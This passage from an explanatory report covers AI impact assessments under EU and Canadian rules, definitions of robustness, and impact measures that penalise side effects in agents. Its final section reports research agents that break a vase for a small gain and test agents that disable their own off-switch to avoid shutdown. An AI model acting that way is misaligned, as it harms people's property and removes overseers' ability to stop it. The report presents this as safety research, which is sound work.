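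The provider must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. It must also evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse and any risks that monitoring reveals after release. It must then adopt measures against these risks, first by changing the design where technically feasible, then by adding controls, and by giving users information and training. The remaining risk must be acceptable. Before release, the provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance.

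"Reasonably foreseeable" refers to what a provider ought to have expected, so it is not enough for a provider to say that nobody predicted the harm. The racial gap in the hospital risk score would probably have counted as foreseeable. More harms also become foreseeable as public knowledge grows, so the emergent misalignment of fine-tuned chatbots probably would not have counted before 2025 but would now. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, similarly reads the Act as requiring measures that reflect the state of the art.

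Effects that arise only through use are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the risks include those from a system's interaction with its environment. A company could still object that it can't predict what people will do. According to Matias and Wright, Facebook's Nick Clegg made the related argument that the company bears less responsibility for what its algorithms do because they are predictable but respond to unpredictable humans. This defence is weak when the kind of effect is predictable, as when higher interest rates cause more defaults.

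The third paragraph of Article 9 limits the provider's duties to risks it can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by supplying technical information. If charging software from seven companies overloads a shared supply, each company may be able to foresee the problem but not solve it alone. A provider could argue that the article doesn't cover such a risk, even if all seven companies foresaw it.

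*Article 27*, also published by the European Commission, places a separate duty on deployers, the organisations that use a system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, though there is an exception for systems used in critical infrastructure. The assessment has six parts:

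- how the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use it
- which groups of people the use is likely to affect
- which specific harms are likely to affect them
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how it will handle complaints

The benefits department would have to carry out this assessment if it were in Europe. Article 27 would lead it to consider claimants in its own region, whom a distant software company might know little about. But none of the six parts includes consulting those claimants, and the word "likely" could lead a department to leave out rare but severe harms. The deployer sends its results to a supervisory authority on a standard form. In similar cases, it may reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider, which saves work but loses some local knowledge.

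Neither duty applied yet in December 2026. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, at least for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or benefits. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules on high-risk systems will apply from 2 August 2028.

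The main reasons were late technical standards and slow national preparations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. Companies that meet such standards are legally presumed to comply, so without the standards a provider has to guess what "acceptable" risk means.

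Systems already on the market before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A change in design is a poor trigger for dealing with side effects. A fraud model can start to flag one group of claimants more and more often because officers keep feeding it new results, even though its designers have changed nothing.

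### What organisations have done

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024) reports that the Canadian agencies that have completed assessments include the employment, transport and veterans departments and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. A published assessment gives the system's impact level and the reasons for it, so outsiders can see how a department described its own system. Outsiders could learn less than this about the hospital risk score before researchers obtained the records.

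The published assessments cover only some of the government's AI systems. The government also drew on access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament to compile its first public register of AI systems. Departments may still have followed the rules, since a system that plays no part in an administrative decision needs no assessment.

It is much harder to tell whether the assessments changed anything. Departments must publish the final version before a system goes into production, but they don't have to publish the earlier one. If a department abandons a project after the first assessment, the public may never see a document. If it fixes a fault between the two versions, the published one may describe only the improved system. The published assessments would therefore look much the same whether the scheme was preventing harm or doing very little. Publishing both versions,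 including those for abandoned projects, would help to settle the question. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, listed the timing of publication among the scheme's challenges.

New York City's law on hiring algorithms is a useful comparison, because it requires a measurement by an outsider instead of a forecast by the user. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor check it within the past year. It must also publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group:

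impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group.

If the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. A similar comparison would have exposed the problem with the hospital risk score. But the law doesn't require the employer to act on a low ratio, or the audit to cover age or disability.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Nathan Matias and colleagues had student investigators look for the required documents at 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, which means fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit that the investigators could find.

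The 95% did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision and leaves employers to judge whether theirs do. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool doesn't count, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Independent auditors are of limited use in any scheme where the organisation decides whether it needs one. Canada's rules leave less room for this because they also cover systems that only support a decision. Canadian departments also answer to a central body, the Treasury Board, while most private employers have no equivalent.

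### Criticisms and replies

An assessment can record only the harms that somebody thinks of. Canada's instruction to give unknown risks the lowest score makes this worse. Tools that help people imagine harms can lengthen the list, but a better defence of assessments is that some of the duties they trigger also protect against harms nobody listed. If the benefits department must explain each suspension and offer an appeal, a seasonal worker can complain about a fault that the team never imagined. Having a person make the final decision can also catch such faults, though the doctors in the hospital case corrected little. However, the strictest duties depend on a system's impact level, which itself depends on the harms that officials foresaw. A cautious government would make explanations and appeals compulsory for every system that can take something away from people, whatever its score.

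In 2021, Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and colleagues made the subtler criticism that assessors construct an "impact" so that they can measure it and hold someone accountable, while a harm is what happens to a person. The impacts may not match the harms, especially when the people harmed have no say in defining the impacts. In the terms of this report, an impact is a proxy for harm, and it can fail as medical spending failed as a proxy for need. The benefits department might measure its impact by the average time it takes to restore a wrongly suspended payment. An average of ten days could look excellent even if a family lost its home because its rent was due on the fifth day.

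Any scheme that compares systems needs some such measure, so the criticism is better answered by letting affected people help choose the measures and by checking them later against complaints and appeals. Canada moved a little in this direction with the 2025 revision of its questionnaire, which added more detailed questions about impacts and more space to explain them. But consultation still accounts for only 10 of the 77 points.

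Governments also have trouble saying what score is good enough. A witness who had worked on the Canadian directive told parliamentarians, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that people implementing it had looked for the standard they needed to meet, but "Unfortunately, that wasn't developed". Europe has a similar problem because its standards are late.

Another objection is that a document written once can't describe a system that keeps changing. Matias and Wright give the example of Wilmer Catalan-Ramirez, a Chicago man with no criminal record. After he was hurt in a drive-by shooting, his name went onto a police list that an algorithm helped to rank, and in 2017 immigration agents seized him at home. Matias and Wright argue that a bias evaluation could not have protected him. The list was designed to direct police towards people who already had more contact with them, and each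 new contact fed back into the ranking. They also doubt whether anyone knows how to change such systems for the better, and this doubt applies to any remedy an assessor might recommend.

Both governments have partly addressed the concern about timing. Article 9 describes risk management as continuous, and Canadian departments must update their assessments on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes. The Canadian guidance describes risks as "difficult to fully anticipate" during development and suggests more frequent reviews for high-volume or high-impact systems. Scheduled updates matter more than those prompted by changes to the system, because a feedback loop can transform a system's effects without changing its function or scope. But the quality of a review depends on the evidence officials have collected since the last one. Regular reviews also do not resolve the doubt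 about remedies, although an assessor may still be able to recommend a ban if nobody knows how to correct a feedback loop. In June 2020, Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing.

Organisations mostly assess themselves. In Canada, the official responsible for the programme is normally also responsible for the assessment. Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the provider is the first to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Both have reasons to want the system released, and they can easily leave out a harm that looks unlikely.

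Insiders know the model and the data best, which is the usual defence of in-house assessment, but claimants or patients may understand the effects better. Outside review is the obvious remedy, and the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* confirms that departments must arrange one from Level II upwards. Reviewers also need access, and the Canadian directive reserves the government's right to inspect and test proprietary software it licenses, and to authorise outsiders to do so.

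Private companies have no such obligation in most places, and they can often refuse access by claiming trade secrecy. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Katyal accepts that companies will have to do much of the work themselves because American legislators have been reluctant to act. Katyal proposes that companies write "human impact statements", combined with legal protection for whistleblowers. The two measures fit together because an employee who knows that colleagues left a risk out of a statement may be the only person able to report it.

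## What "robust to unanticipated harm" could mean

Impact assessments miss some harms, so people may want systems that are robust to harms the assessors did not anticipate. Whether that is possible depends on what "robust" means. In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues surveyed hundreds of papers on robust AI and found the notion "ill-defined", with different branches of the field using the word to mean different things.

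### Filling in the blanks

The most useful general definition comes from two philosophers, Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*. A target is robust to a modifier if the target stays stable, within a tolerance, whenever the modifier changes in one of the ways that make up a stated domain. In symbols, *T* is robust to *M* if

d(*T*, *T* | do(*M* = *m*)) ≤ α for every *m* in *D*.

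Here *T* is the target's value under the original conditions, and *T* | do(*M* = *m*) is its value after someone sets the modifier to *m*. The function d measures the distance between the two values, α is the tolerance, and *D* is the domain. The "do" marks an intervention. For example, a hospital that wants to know whether a diagnostic model will stay accurate with a new scanner must ask what would happen if it changed the scanner. The model's accuracy at clinics that already own that scanner isn't enough to tell, because those clinics may also have sicker patients.

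Freiesleben and Grote's running example is a model that detects COVID-19 from X-rays. This table fills in every blank for such a model, with invented numbers.

| Part of the definition | Value in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Target *T* | Share of X-rays the model diagnoses correctly (95% on the original scanner) |
| Modifier *M* | The scanner |
| Domain *D* | Four other scanners that the hospital group owns |
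| Distance d | Difference in percentage points |
| Tolerance α | 3 points |

Suppose the model scores 94%, 96%, 93% and 92.5% on the four scanners. The largest change is 2.5 points, so the model is robust. If the group then buys a fifth scanner and the model scores 80% on it, the model is still robust across the original four scanners but not across all five. Robustness in this sense ignores probability, so a single bad scanner in the domain breaks it even if the hospital uses that scanner only once a year.

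The choice of target can also determine whether a model counts as robust. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a model may look more robust under some measures of accuracy than under others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease. On the original scanner, the model detects 80 of them and correctly clears 870 of the 900 healthy patients, so it is right 95% of the time. On another scanner, it detects only 60 but still clears 870, so it is right 93% of the time. Overall accuracy has fallen by 2 points, which is within the tolerance, but the share of sick patients detected has fallen by 20 points.

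Which measure should stay stable depends on which mistakes do the most harm. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) compare a video filter for children with a shoplifting detector. The filter should almost never let a harmful video through, even if it blocks many harmless ones. A shop may tolerate false alarms as long as the detector catches most thieves.

Freiesleben and Grote argue that universal domains, which include every possible change, "generally make little sense", because there are always some conditions under which a model's performance drops. A model that is right 95% of the time would be wrong every time at a clinic that saw only the other 5% of cases. Even a perfect model can fail if the disease itself changes. Loss of smell, for example, was a clear sign of COVID-19 in 2020, but was less common with the variants of late 2022.

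### Training for the worst case in a set

Developers can also aim for robustness during training. Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss on one distribution of data. Distributionally robust optimisation considers a whole set of distributions, *U*, and looks for the model that does best on whichever member of the set is worst for it. With θ for the model's parameters and ℓ(*Z*; θ) for the penalty on a case *Z*, the objective is

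min over θ of max over *Q* in *U* of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *Q*.

Suppose 90% of the training X-rays come from fixed scanners and 10% from portable ones, and the developer has to choose between two models.

| | Error on fixed scanners | Error on portable scanners | Average error in training | Worst error over all mixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 4% | 20% | 5.6% | 20% |
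| Model 2 | 7% | 9% | 7.2% | 9% |

Ordinary training picks Model 1, because its error is 5.6% and Model 2's is 7.2%. If *U* contains every mix of fixed and portable scanners, the robust objective picks Model 2. Model 2's error cannot exceed 9% in any hospital that uses only these two kinds of scanner, provided that the error on each kind stays the same.

The result depends heavily on where the set *U* ends. If *q* is the share of portable scans, Model 1's error is (4 + 16*q*)% and Model 2's is (7 + 2*q*)%. Suppose the developer expects *q* never to exceed 20% and limits *U* to that range. Model 1's worst error is 7.2% and Model 2's is 7.4%, so the robust objective picks Model 1. In an emergency, a hospital may have to take 40% of its X-rays at the bedside with portable machines. Model 1 would then be wrong 10.4% of the time and Model 2 7.8%. The robust objective picked the model that does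 worse in the emergency because *U* did not include a share that high.

Including every mix doesn't protect against a new kind of scanner either. Suppose a hospital buys a new brand on which Model 2 is wrong 40% of the time. If a tenth of the hospital's scans come from the new machine and the rest from portable ones, the error is 0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × 40% = 12.1%. This is consistent with the 9% guarantee, which didn't cover the new brand.

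### What official definitions ask for

Governments and standards bodies use "robust" for several different demands. An expert group appointed by the European Commission presented the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which later became a basis for the AI Act. According to the passage on technical robustness, quoted in PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, systems should behave as intended while "minimizing unintentional and unexpected harm, and preventing unacceptable harm". This also applies when the environment changes or when people or machines interact with the system in a hostile way.

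This definition is the only one of the main definitions that applies "unexpected" to the harm itself, and it is the hardest to satisfy. Developers must prevent unacceptable harm but need only minimise unexpected harm, and some harms are both. The European Commission's own web summary mentions only "unintentional" harm, which changes the meaning because people often expect harms they don't intend.

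The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, words its principle more cautiously. Under the current text of *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, systems should function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety or security risks in normal use, "foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions". The last phrase could include conditions that nobody foresaw. A separate clause says there should be ways to override, repair or decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in an undesired way. This clause applies even if nobody predicted the behaviour.

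The AI Act is narrower. *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans, and requires providers to address feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. The article does not mention harm or surprise. *Recital 75*, in the Act's preamble, adds "unexpected situations" and harmful behaviour, and suggests that a system could stop safely when operating outside "predetermined boundaries". The stated domain then acts as a safeguard, but only if the system can detect that it has left it. Stopping also has side effects, as patients in Thailand found when the eye-screening system rejected their photographs.

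The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework, which it is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows a definition of robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances". It adds that these include uses "not initially anticipated", and that a system should minimise potential harm to people in an "unexpected setting".

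| Text | What should hold | Under what conditions | Does it mention unexpected harm? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Intended behaviour, with as little harm as possible | Changes in the environment, hostile people or machines | Yes |
| OECD | Appropriate function, no unreasonable risk | Normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, other adverse conditions | No, but the override clause could cover it |
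| AI Act, Article 15 | Consistent performance | Errors, faults, inconsistencies | No |
| NIST | Performance, with as little harm as possible | A variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses | Only harm in an unexpected setting |

An algorithm can cause unexpected harm in the setting it was designed for. The hospital risk score did so among the patients its makers had planned for, without any error or fault in the software. Of the four definitions, only the expert group's clearly covers this case.

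Small differences in wording can also make a definition of robustness impossible to meet or trivially easy. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the international standard on neural networks that Europe has adopted defines robustness as maintaining performance under "any circumstances". No useful system meets that definition if it is taken literally. If a definition instead requires only "a variety" of circumstances, a developer could claim to meet it after testing a system under two sets of them.

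Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph and systems that are "as resilient as possible" in another, but it sets no numerical threshold. Nolte and colleagues read the second, stricter phrase as explaining the first, though the Act also lets providers balance robustness against other requirements. A draft European standard on accuracy and robustness, listed as prEN 18229-2 in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), is supposed to supply the detail. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers a non-binding guide. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a question about what numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness, which leaves providers to choose one.

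### Can anyone show that a system withstands surprises?

The definition and the failures at the edge of the set suggest an argument that the expert group's demand is impossible to meet:

- P1: A system is robust only relative to a stated domain.
- P2: Unanticipated harms come from outside any stated domain.
- Conclusion: Nobody can show that a system is robust to unanticipated harms.

P1 is hard to deny if a claim of robustness has to be testable. COHUBICOL (2021), a research project on law and computing, points out that even a mathematical proof covers only what is in the model of the system and its surroundings. P2 is much weaker, because people can define a domain without listing the causes in it. For example, a bridge that can carry any lorry up to 40 tonnes will carry a 35-tonne lorry even if the engineers had never heard of its cargo.

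Some guarantees for AI work the same way. Certified robustness, as Tocchetti and colleagues describe it, guarantees that a classification stays the same for every input within a set range. If the range allows each pixel of an X-ray to change in brightness by up to 1%, the guarantee covers any change that small, whether it comes from dust, electrical noise, an ageing detector or a hacker, and whether or not anyone anticipated it. It doesn't cover a patient who lies at an odd angle, because that changes many pixels by far more than 1%.

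Developers can do something similar with groups of people. They can define *U* as every possible subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the training cases, rather than naming particular groups. The robust objective then protects groups that nobody has thought of. But covering so many subgroups weakens the guarantee. If Model 1 makes 56 errors in 1,000 cases, some subgroup of 100 contains all 56, so the guarantee is only that no subgroup's error rate exceeds 56%. For Model 2, with 72 errors, the limit is 72%. These guarantees are true but nearly useless, and they favour Model 1, which does worse on portable scanners. They also don't cover the new brand of scanner, because no subgroup of the training data contains it.

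A wide domain *D* helps when people know which harm to prevent but not what might cause it. For example, the benefits department could make it technically impossible for its fraud model to suspend a payment for more than two days without a person's approval. The limit would apply whether the cause was a bug, a feedback loop or a malicious employee, provided that none of them could switch it off. But however wide *D* is, the limit would not prevent a harm that is missing from *T*, such as leaking the names of suspected claimants.

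Resilience is a different response to P2. NIST describes it as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, or to degrade "safely and gracefully" when necessary. A hospital that can return within a day to choosing patients by hand doesn't need to know why its algorithm failed. According to Nolte and colleagues, the expert group's guidelines suggest fallback plans of this kind, in which a system switches from a statistical model to fixed rules or to a person.

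Organisations can test resilience too. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress tests with extreme loads, checks that staff would notice a change in the data, and "chaos engineering", in which engineers deliberately cause faults in a realistic copy of the working system. A hospital could switch off its algorithm without warning and time the recovery. This would test its response to any failure that has the same effect as a shutdown, whatever the cause.

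Resilience also has limits. It depends on somebody noticing that something is wrong, and nothing about the risk score looked like a disturbance. Restoring the score to normal function would have restored the bias. Some harms also can't be undone, so even a quick recovery may come too late for the people already hurt. Resilience doesn't require a list of causes, but it does require decisions about which functions to restore, how quickly, and after how large a failure. Because resilience is still relative to those decisions, P1 still holds.

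Hidden tests can provide some evidence of how a system handles surprises. Outsiders could invent disturbances and keep them secret until the developers have finished the system, so that only the outsiders would have foreseen them. If the system survived 100 independent tests of this kind, the rule of three would put the share of similar surprises that could break it below about 3%, with 95% confidence. But the bound applies only to surprises like those the outsiders thought of, and only to harms they measured.

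Nobody can show that a system is robust to *every* unanticipated harm, and in that sense the conclusion is true. But it is false if it means that nobody can show anything about unanticipated causes, because developers can limit particular harms whatever the cause, and organisations can show that they recover from particular kinds of failure.

### Hornischer's impossibility result

A different argument, from Hornischer's *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (2025), suggests that a strong form of robustness is impossible even when people have listed every disturbance. The argument uses modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. In Hornischer's definition, a system *robustly* shows a behaviour on an input if it shows that behaviour on all relevantly similar inputs.

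Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loans using a credit score in whole points from 300 to 850, and treats two applicants as similar if their scores differ by at most one point. The bank wants every approval to be robust. If the model approves someone with 700 points, it must also approve someone with 699. That approval must be robust too, so the model must approve someone with 698, and so on down to 300. The same reasoning works upwards, so the model must approve everybody or nobody.

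This argument needs a chain of realistic inputs from one end to the other. Hornischer's main theorem doesn't. It relies on four principles about trustworthy behaviour, illustrated here with loan approval:

- **Factivity.** If the model robustly approves an applicant, it approves that applicant.
- **Robustness.** If approval is trustworthy, the model approves only applicants whom it robustly approves.
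- **Countermodels.** If approval is trustworthy and the model doesn't approve everyone, there is someone it robustly rejects, such as an applicant with no income and large debts.
- **Moore-closure.** If approval is trustworthy, so is the property of not being easy to trick into approval. An applicant has this property if the model either approves them or robustly rejects them.

Each principle sounds reasonable, but together they rule out any boundary between approval and rejection. If the model approves one of the applicants similar to you, it approves all of them.

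The proof adapts a puzzle that the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963, based on an argument by an anonymous referee later identified as Alonzo Church. The puzzle shows that if every truth *can* be known, every truth already *is* known. If some truth *p* is unknown, then "*p* is true and nobody knows it" is also true. But nobody can know this second truth, because anyone who knew it would know *p*, which would make it false.

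Hornischer replaces "known" with "robustly shown" and "possible" with "on some input". The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a near miss, an applicant whom the model rejects even though it would approve someone similar.
2. Call an applicant "settled" if the model either approves them or robustly rejects them. The near miss is not settled. By Moore-closure, being settled is a trustworthy property.
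3. By Countermodels, there must then be an applicant, say Sam, who is robustly unsettled. This means that everyone similar to Sam is unsettled. By Factivity, so is Sam.
4. The model rejects all unsettled applicants, so it rejects everyone similar to Sam.
5. But then the model robustly rejects Sam, so Sam is settled, which contradicts step 3.

There are therefore no near misses. By the Robustness principle, anyone the model approves has only approved neighbours, so the boundary disappears.

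Which principle to give up depends on what "similar" means. If it means within a fixed margin, such as one point, all four principles hold and the result is unavoidable. The result is harmless when the classes are far apart, with no realistic cases in between. Lending does have realistic cases in between, and Hornischer concludes that a fixed margin is too strong a requirement in general.

The margin could instead shrink near the boundary. If the bank measures scores continuously and approves everyone above 600, an applicant with 600.001 has a margin of 0.001. Countermodels then fails, because only an applicant with exactly 600 is unsettled, and that person has settled neighbours however small the margin. But this version is too weak, because an ordinary neural network that outputs "yes" above a confidence threshold would pass automatically, however badly its developers had trained it.

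Hornischer's third option requires only that the behaviour be likely, say with a probability above 70%, on similar inputs drawn at random. Factivity can then fail, since the model may reject an applicant while approving most similar people. But the theorem needs only a weaker version of Factivity, so another of its conditions must fail, and in Hornischer's example it is again Countermodels. Hornischer finds this option promising but unfinished. One difficulty is that two behaviours may each have a probability of 80% but only a 60% probability of occurring together, so each is robust but the combination is not.

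A lender could also give up the Robustness principle near the cut-off and send borderline applicants to a loan officer. There would still be a boundary, but a one-point drop would turn an approval into a review instead of a rejection. For most purposes this seems the most sensible answer, because the main problem with a boundary is what happens to the people just beyond it.

The theorem has limited force against claims like the one in the X-ray example, which compare each scanner with one fixed starting point. If accuracy falls from 95% to 92% on a new scanner, the next scanner is still compared with 95%, so no chain of 3-point drops begins. The theorem rules out a fixed safety margin around every trustworthy decision in any system that also has borderline cases. It doesn't rule out stable performance, and it holds even if people know everything that might go wrong.

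### Stable and harmful

A system can satisfy the strictest definition of robustness and still do harm. If a tenth of the patients on every scanner are sick, a COVID-19 model that always answers "healthy" will have the same 90% accuracy on every scanner while missing every case. Freiesleben and Grote would exclude this model, because they think it makes sense to ask about robustness only if a model works well to begin with. They also mention that stability can be a bad sign. Saliency maps are supposed to highlight the parts of an input that a model relied on, but some hardly change when researchers alter the model, so they can't explain how it reached its output.

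A model can meet a requirement for good performance at the start and still use a bad proxy, as the hospital risk score did. Its developers could have used distributionally robust optimisation to minimise its error for whichever group it predicted less accurately, Black or White patients. That would have made its cost predictions more reliable but left the racial gap in place. Greater robustness could even have prolonged the harm, because buyers would have had less reason to re-examine a score that worked equally well in every hospital.

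One remedy is to put harm itself in the target and set an absolute limit. If *H*(*m*) is the amount of harm under conditions *m*, and *h* is the most that anyone will accept, the requirement is

*H*(*m*) ≤ *h* for every *m* in *D*.

A limit on the change in harm would be less useful, because a system that had always done a lot of harm could pass. But *H* has to be something people can measure, such as the difference in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, so it is another proxy and leaves out harms nobody has thought to count.

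COHUBICOL suggests a way to reduce this gap for automated decisions about people. A system that makes such decisions might count as robust if its developers considered unfair outcomes with the people who would suffer them, and if people could contest its decisions afterwards. This kind of robustness is a property of the institution around the algorithm. Like the appeals that Canada's scheme requires, contesting decisions can reveal harms that were never in *H*, but only if people know that they have been harmed.

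### Definitions that someone could test

"Robust to unanticipated harm" has at least four meanings that an organisation could test, all weaker than withstanding everything, which no sensible definition could require. Stable performance is the easiest to measure but the least informative about harm. A limit on a named harm and the capacity to recover come closest to what the expert group seems to have wanted, and they work best together because the limit reduces the damage while people find out what went wrong.

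| Definition | What it demands | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable performance | A chosen measure changes by no more than α under every condition in a stated domain | Test the system under each condition and report the largest change |
| Limited harm | A named harm stays below *h*, whatever the cause, within a domain defined by size | Prove the limit, or attack the system and try to exceed it |
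| Survival of most surprises | The system passes most tests that its developers did not know about | Have outsiders run secret tests, and report the failure rate with its upper bound |
| Resilience | People notice a failure and restore acceptable service within a set time, with little lasting damage | Switch off or disrupt parts of the system without warning, and record the time to detection, the time to recovery and any harm that remains |

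## Building agents that disturb less

Some researchers who build agents, programs that choose a series of actions, try to make the agent change as little as possible beyond what its task requires. They are looking for a safeguard that doesn't require developers to name each harm before limiting it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because its objective gives the vase no value. If the objective also rewards speed, the robot will break the vase to save a second. More generally, an agent that maximises its objective will sacrifice any amount of something the objective doesn't value for the slightest gain.

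A designer who foresees that a robot might break a vase can deduct points for it. But the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested penalising "change to the environment" in general. Such a penalty is now usually called an impact measure. They expected it to help on average because people have arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good.

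### Changed compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two parts. The baseline is the state of the world that designers compare with the actual one, and the deviation measure is a number for how much the two differ. At each step the agent receives

*r* − β*d*(*x*; *b*),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* is the deviation of the actual state *x* from the baseline *b*, and β sets the weight of the penalty. This is a price rather than a ban. A robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs, but a large enough reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Saving a second does not outweigh the penalty for a broken vase.

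The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it works badly when other people or processes also change the environment. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent walks to a goal square. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, an agent with this baseline took the sushi off the belt because the customer eating it would have been irreversible.

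A second option is the state the world would be in if the agent had never done anything. This solves the sushi problem, since the customer would have eaten anyway. But it can reward an agent for undoing its own good work, which researchers call offsetting. In another simulation, the agent earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so it counted as a deviation for as long as it stayed intact. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt.

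*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) avoids offsetting with a "stepwise" baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. The agent is then penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tested with this baseline passed the vase test.

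The stepwise baseline has its own problems. A vase placed on a conveyor belt doesn't break until several steps later, so designers have to simulate the futures with and without the action for some time ahead. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A driverless car on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "follow the road" as a better default for the car, but designers would need a different default for every kind of task.

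### Two ways to measure the change

One deviation measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline. Its weakness is that breaking one vase, like breaking a hundred, is irreversible and gets the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one has no incentive to spare the rest.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, measures how many possibilities the agent has destroyed:

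*d*(*x*; *b*) = (1/*N*) Σ max(*R*(*b*, *s*) − *R*(*x*, *s*), 0).

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*. *R*(*x*, *s*) is how easily the agent can get from *x* to *s*, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. In the simplest version, *R* is 1 for any state the agent can be sure of reaching eventually. The penalty is then the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and no longer can.

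Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some auxiliary goals, which may be random, and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

*R*_AUP(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ|*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅).

*R*(*s*, *a*) is the ordinary reward for action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ is the most reward the agent could collect if it took that action and then pursued auxiliary goal *i*. The denominator puts the penalty on a standard scale, and λ sets its weight. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals, which serve as a sample of what somebody might want later. In one of the test grids, five random goals were enough.

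Because of the bars in the formula, the method penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Suppose an agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch. Disabling the switch makes every auxiliary goal easier to achieve, so a penalty on losses alone would allow it. In tests on five small grids, a version that counted only losses disabled the switch, while the full method passed all five tests. However, the full method had a perfect model of each grid, and a version that learned by trial and error also disabled the switch.

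### A vase on the shortest path

Suppose a robot lives on a grid of two rows and three columns. The top row holds the start, a vase and the goal, in that order, and the bottom row is empty. The robot earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.05 for each move. It can go straight through the vase in two moves, for a score of 0.90, or go around it in four, for 0.80. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, the robot goes through it because that route scores higher.

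A state consists of the robot's position and the vase's condition. The robot can stand on five squares while the vase is intact and on all six once it is broken, which makes eleven states. The robot can reach all eleven from the start but only six after breaking the vase, so the relative reachability penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45, before weighting. Going around the vase incurs no penalty, because the robot can retrace every move.

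For attainable utility preservation, suppose the designer picks four of the eleven states at random as auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point, and two of them include an intact vase. Doing nothing keeps all four within reach, while breaking the vase rules out two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5 before weighting. The table uses the stepwise baseline, with β = 0.5, λ = 0.67 (Turner and colleagues' default), and no discount for delay.

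| Route | Score without penalty | Score with relative reachability | Score with attainable utility preservation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the vase | 0.90 | 0.90 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.67 | 0.90 − 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.57 |
| Round the vase | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

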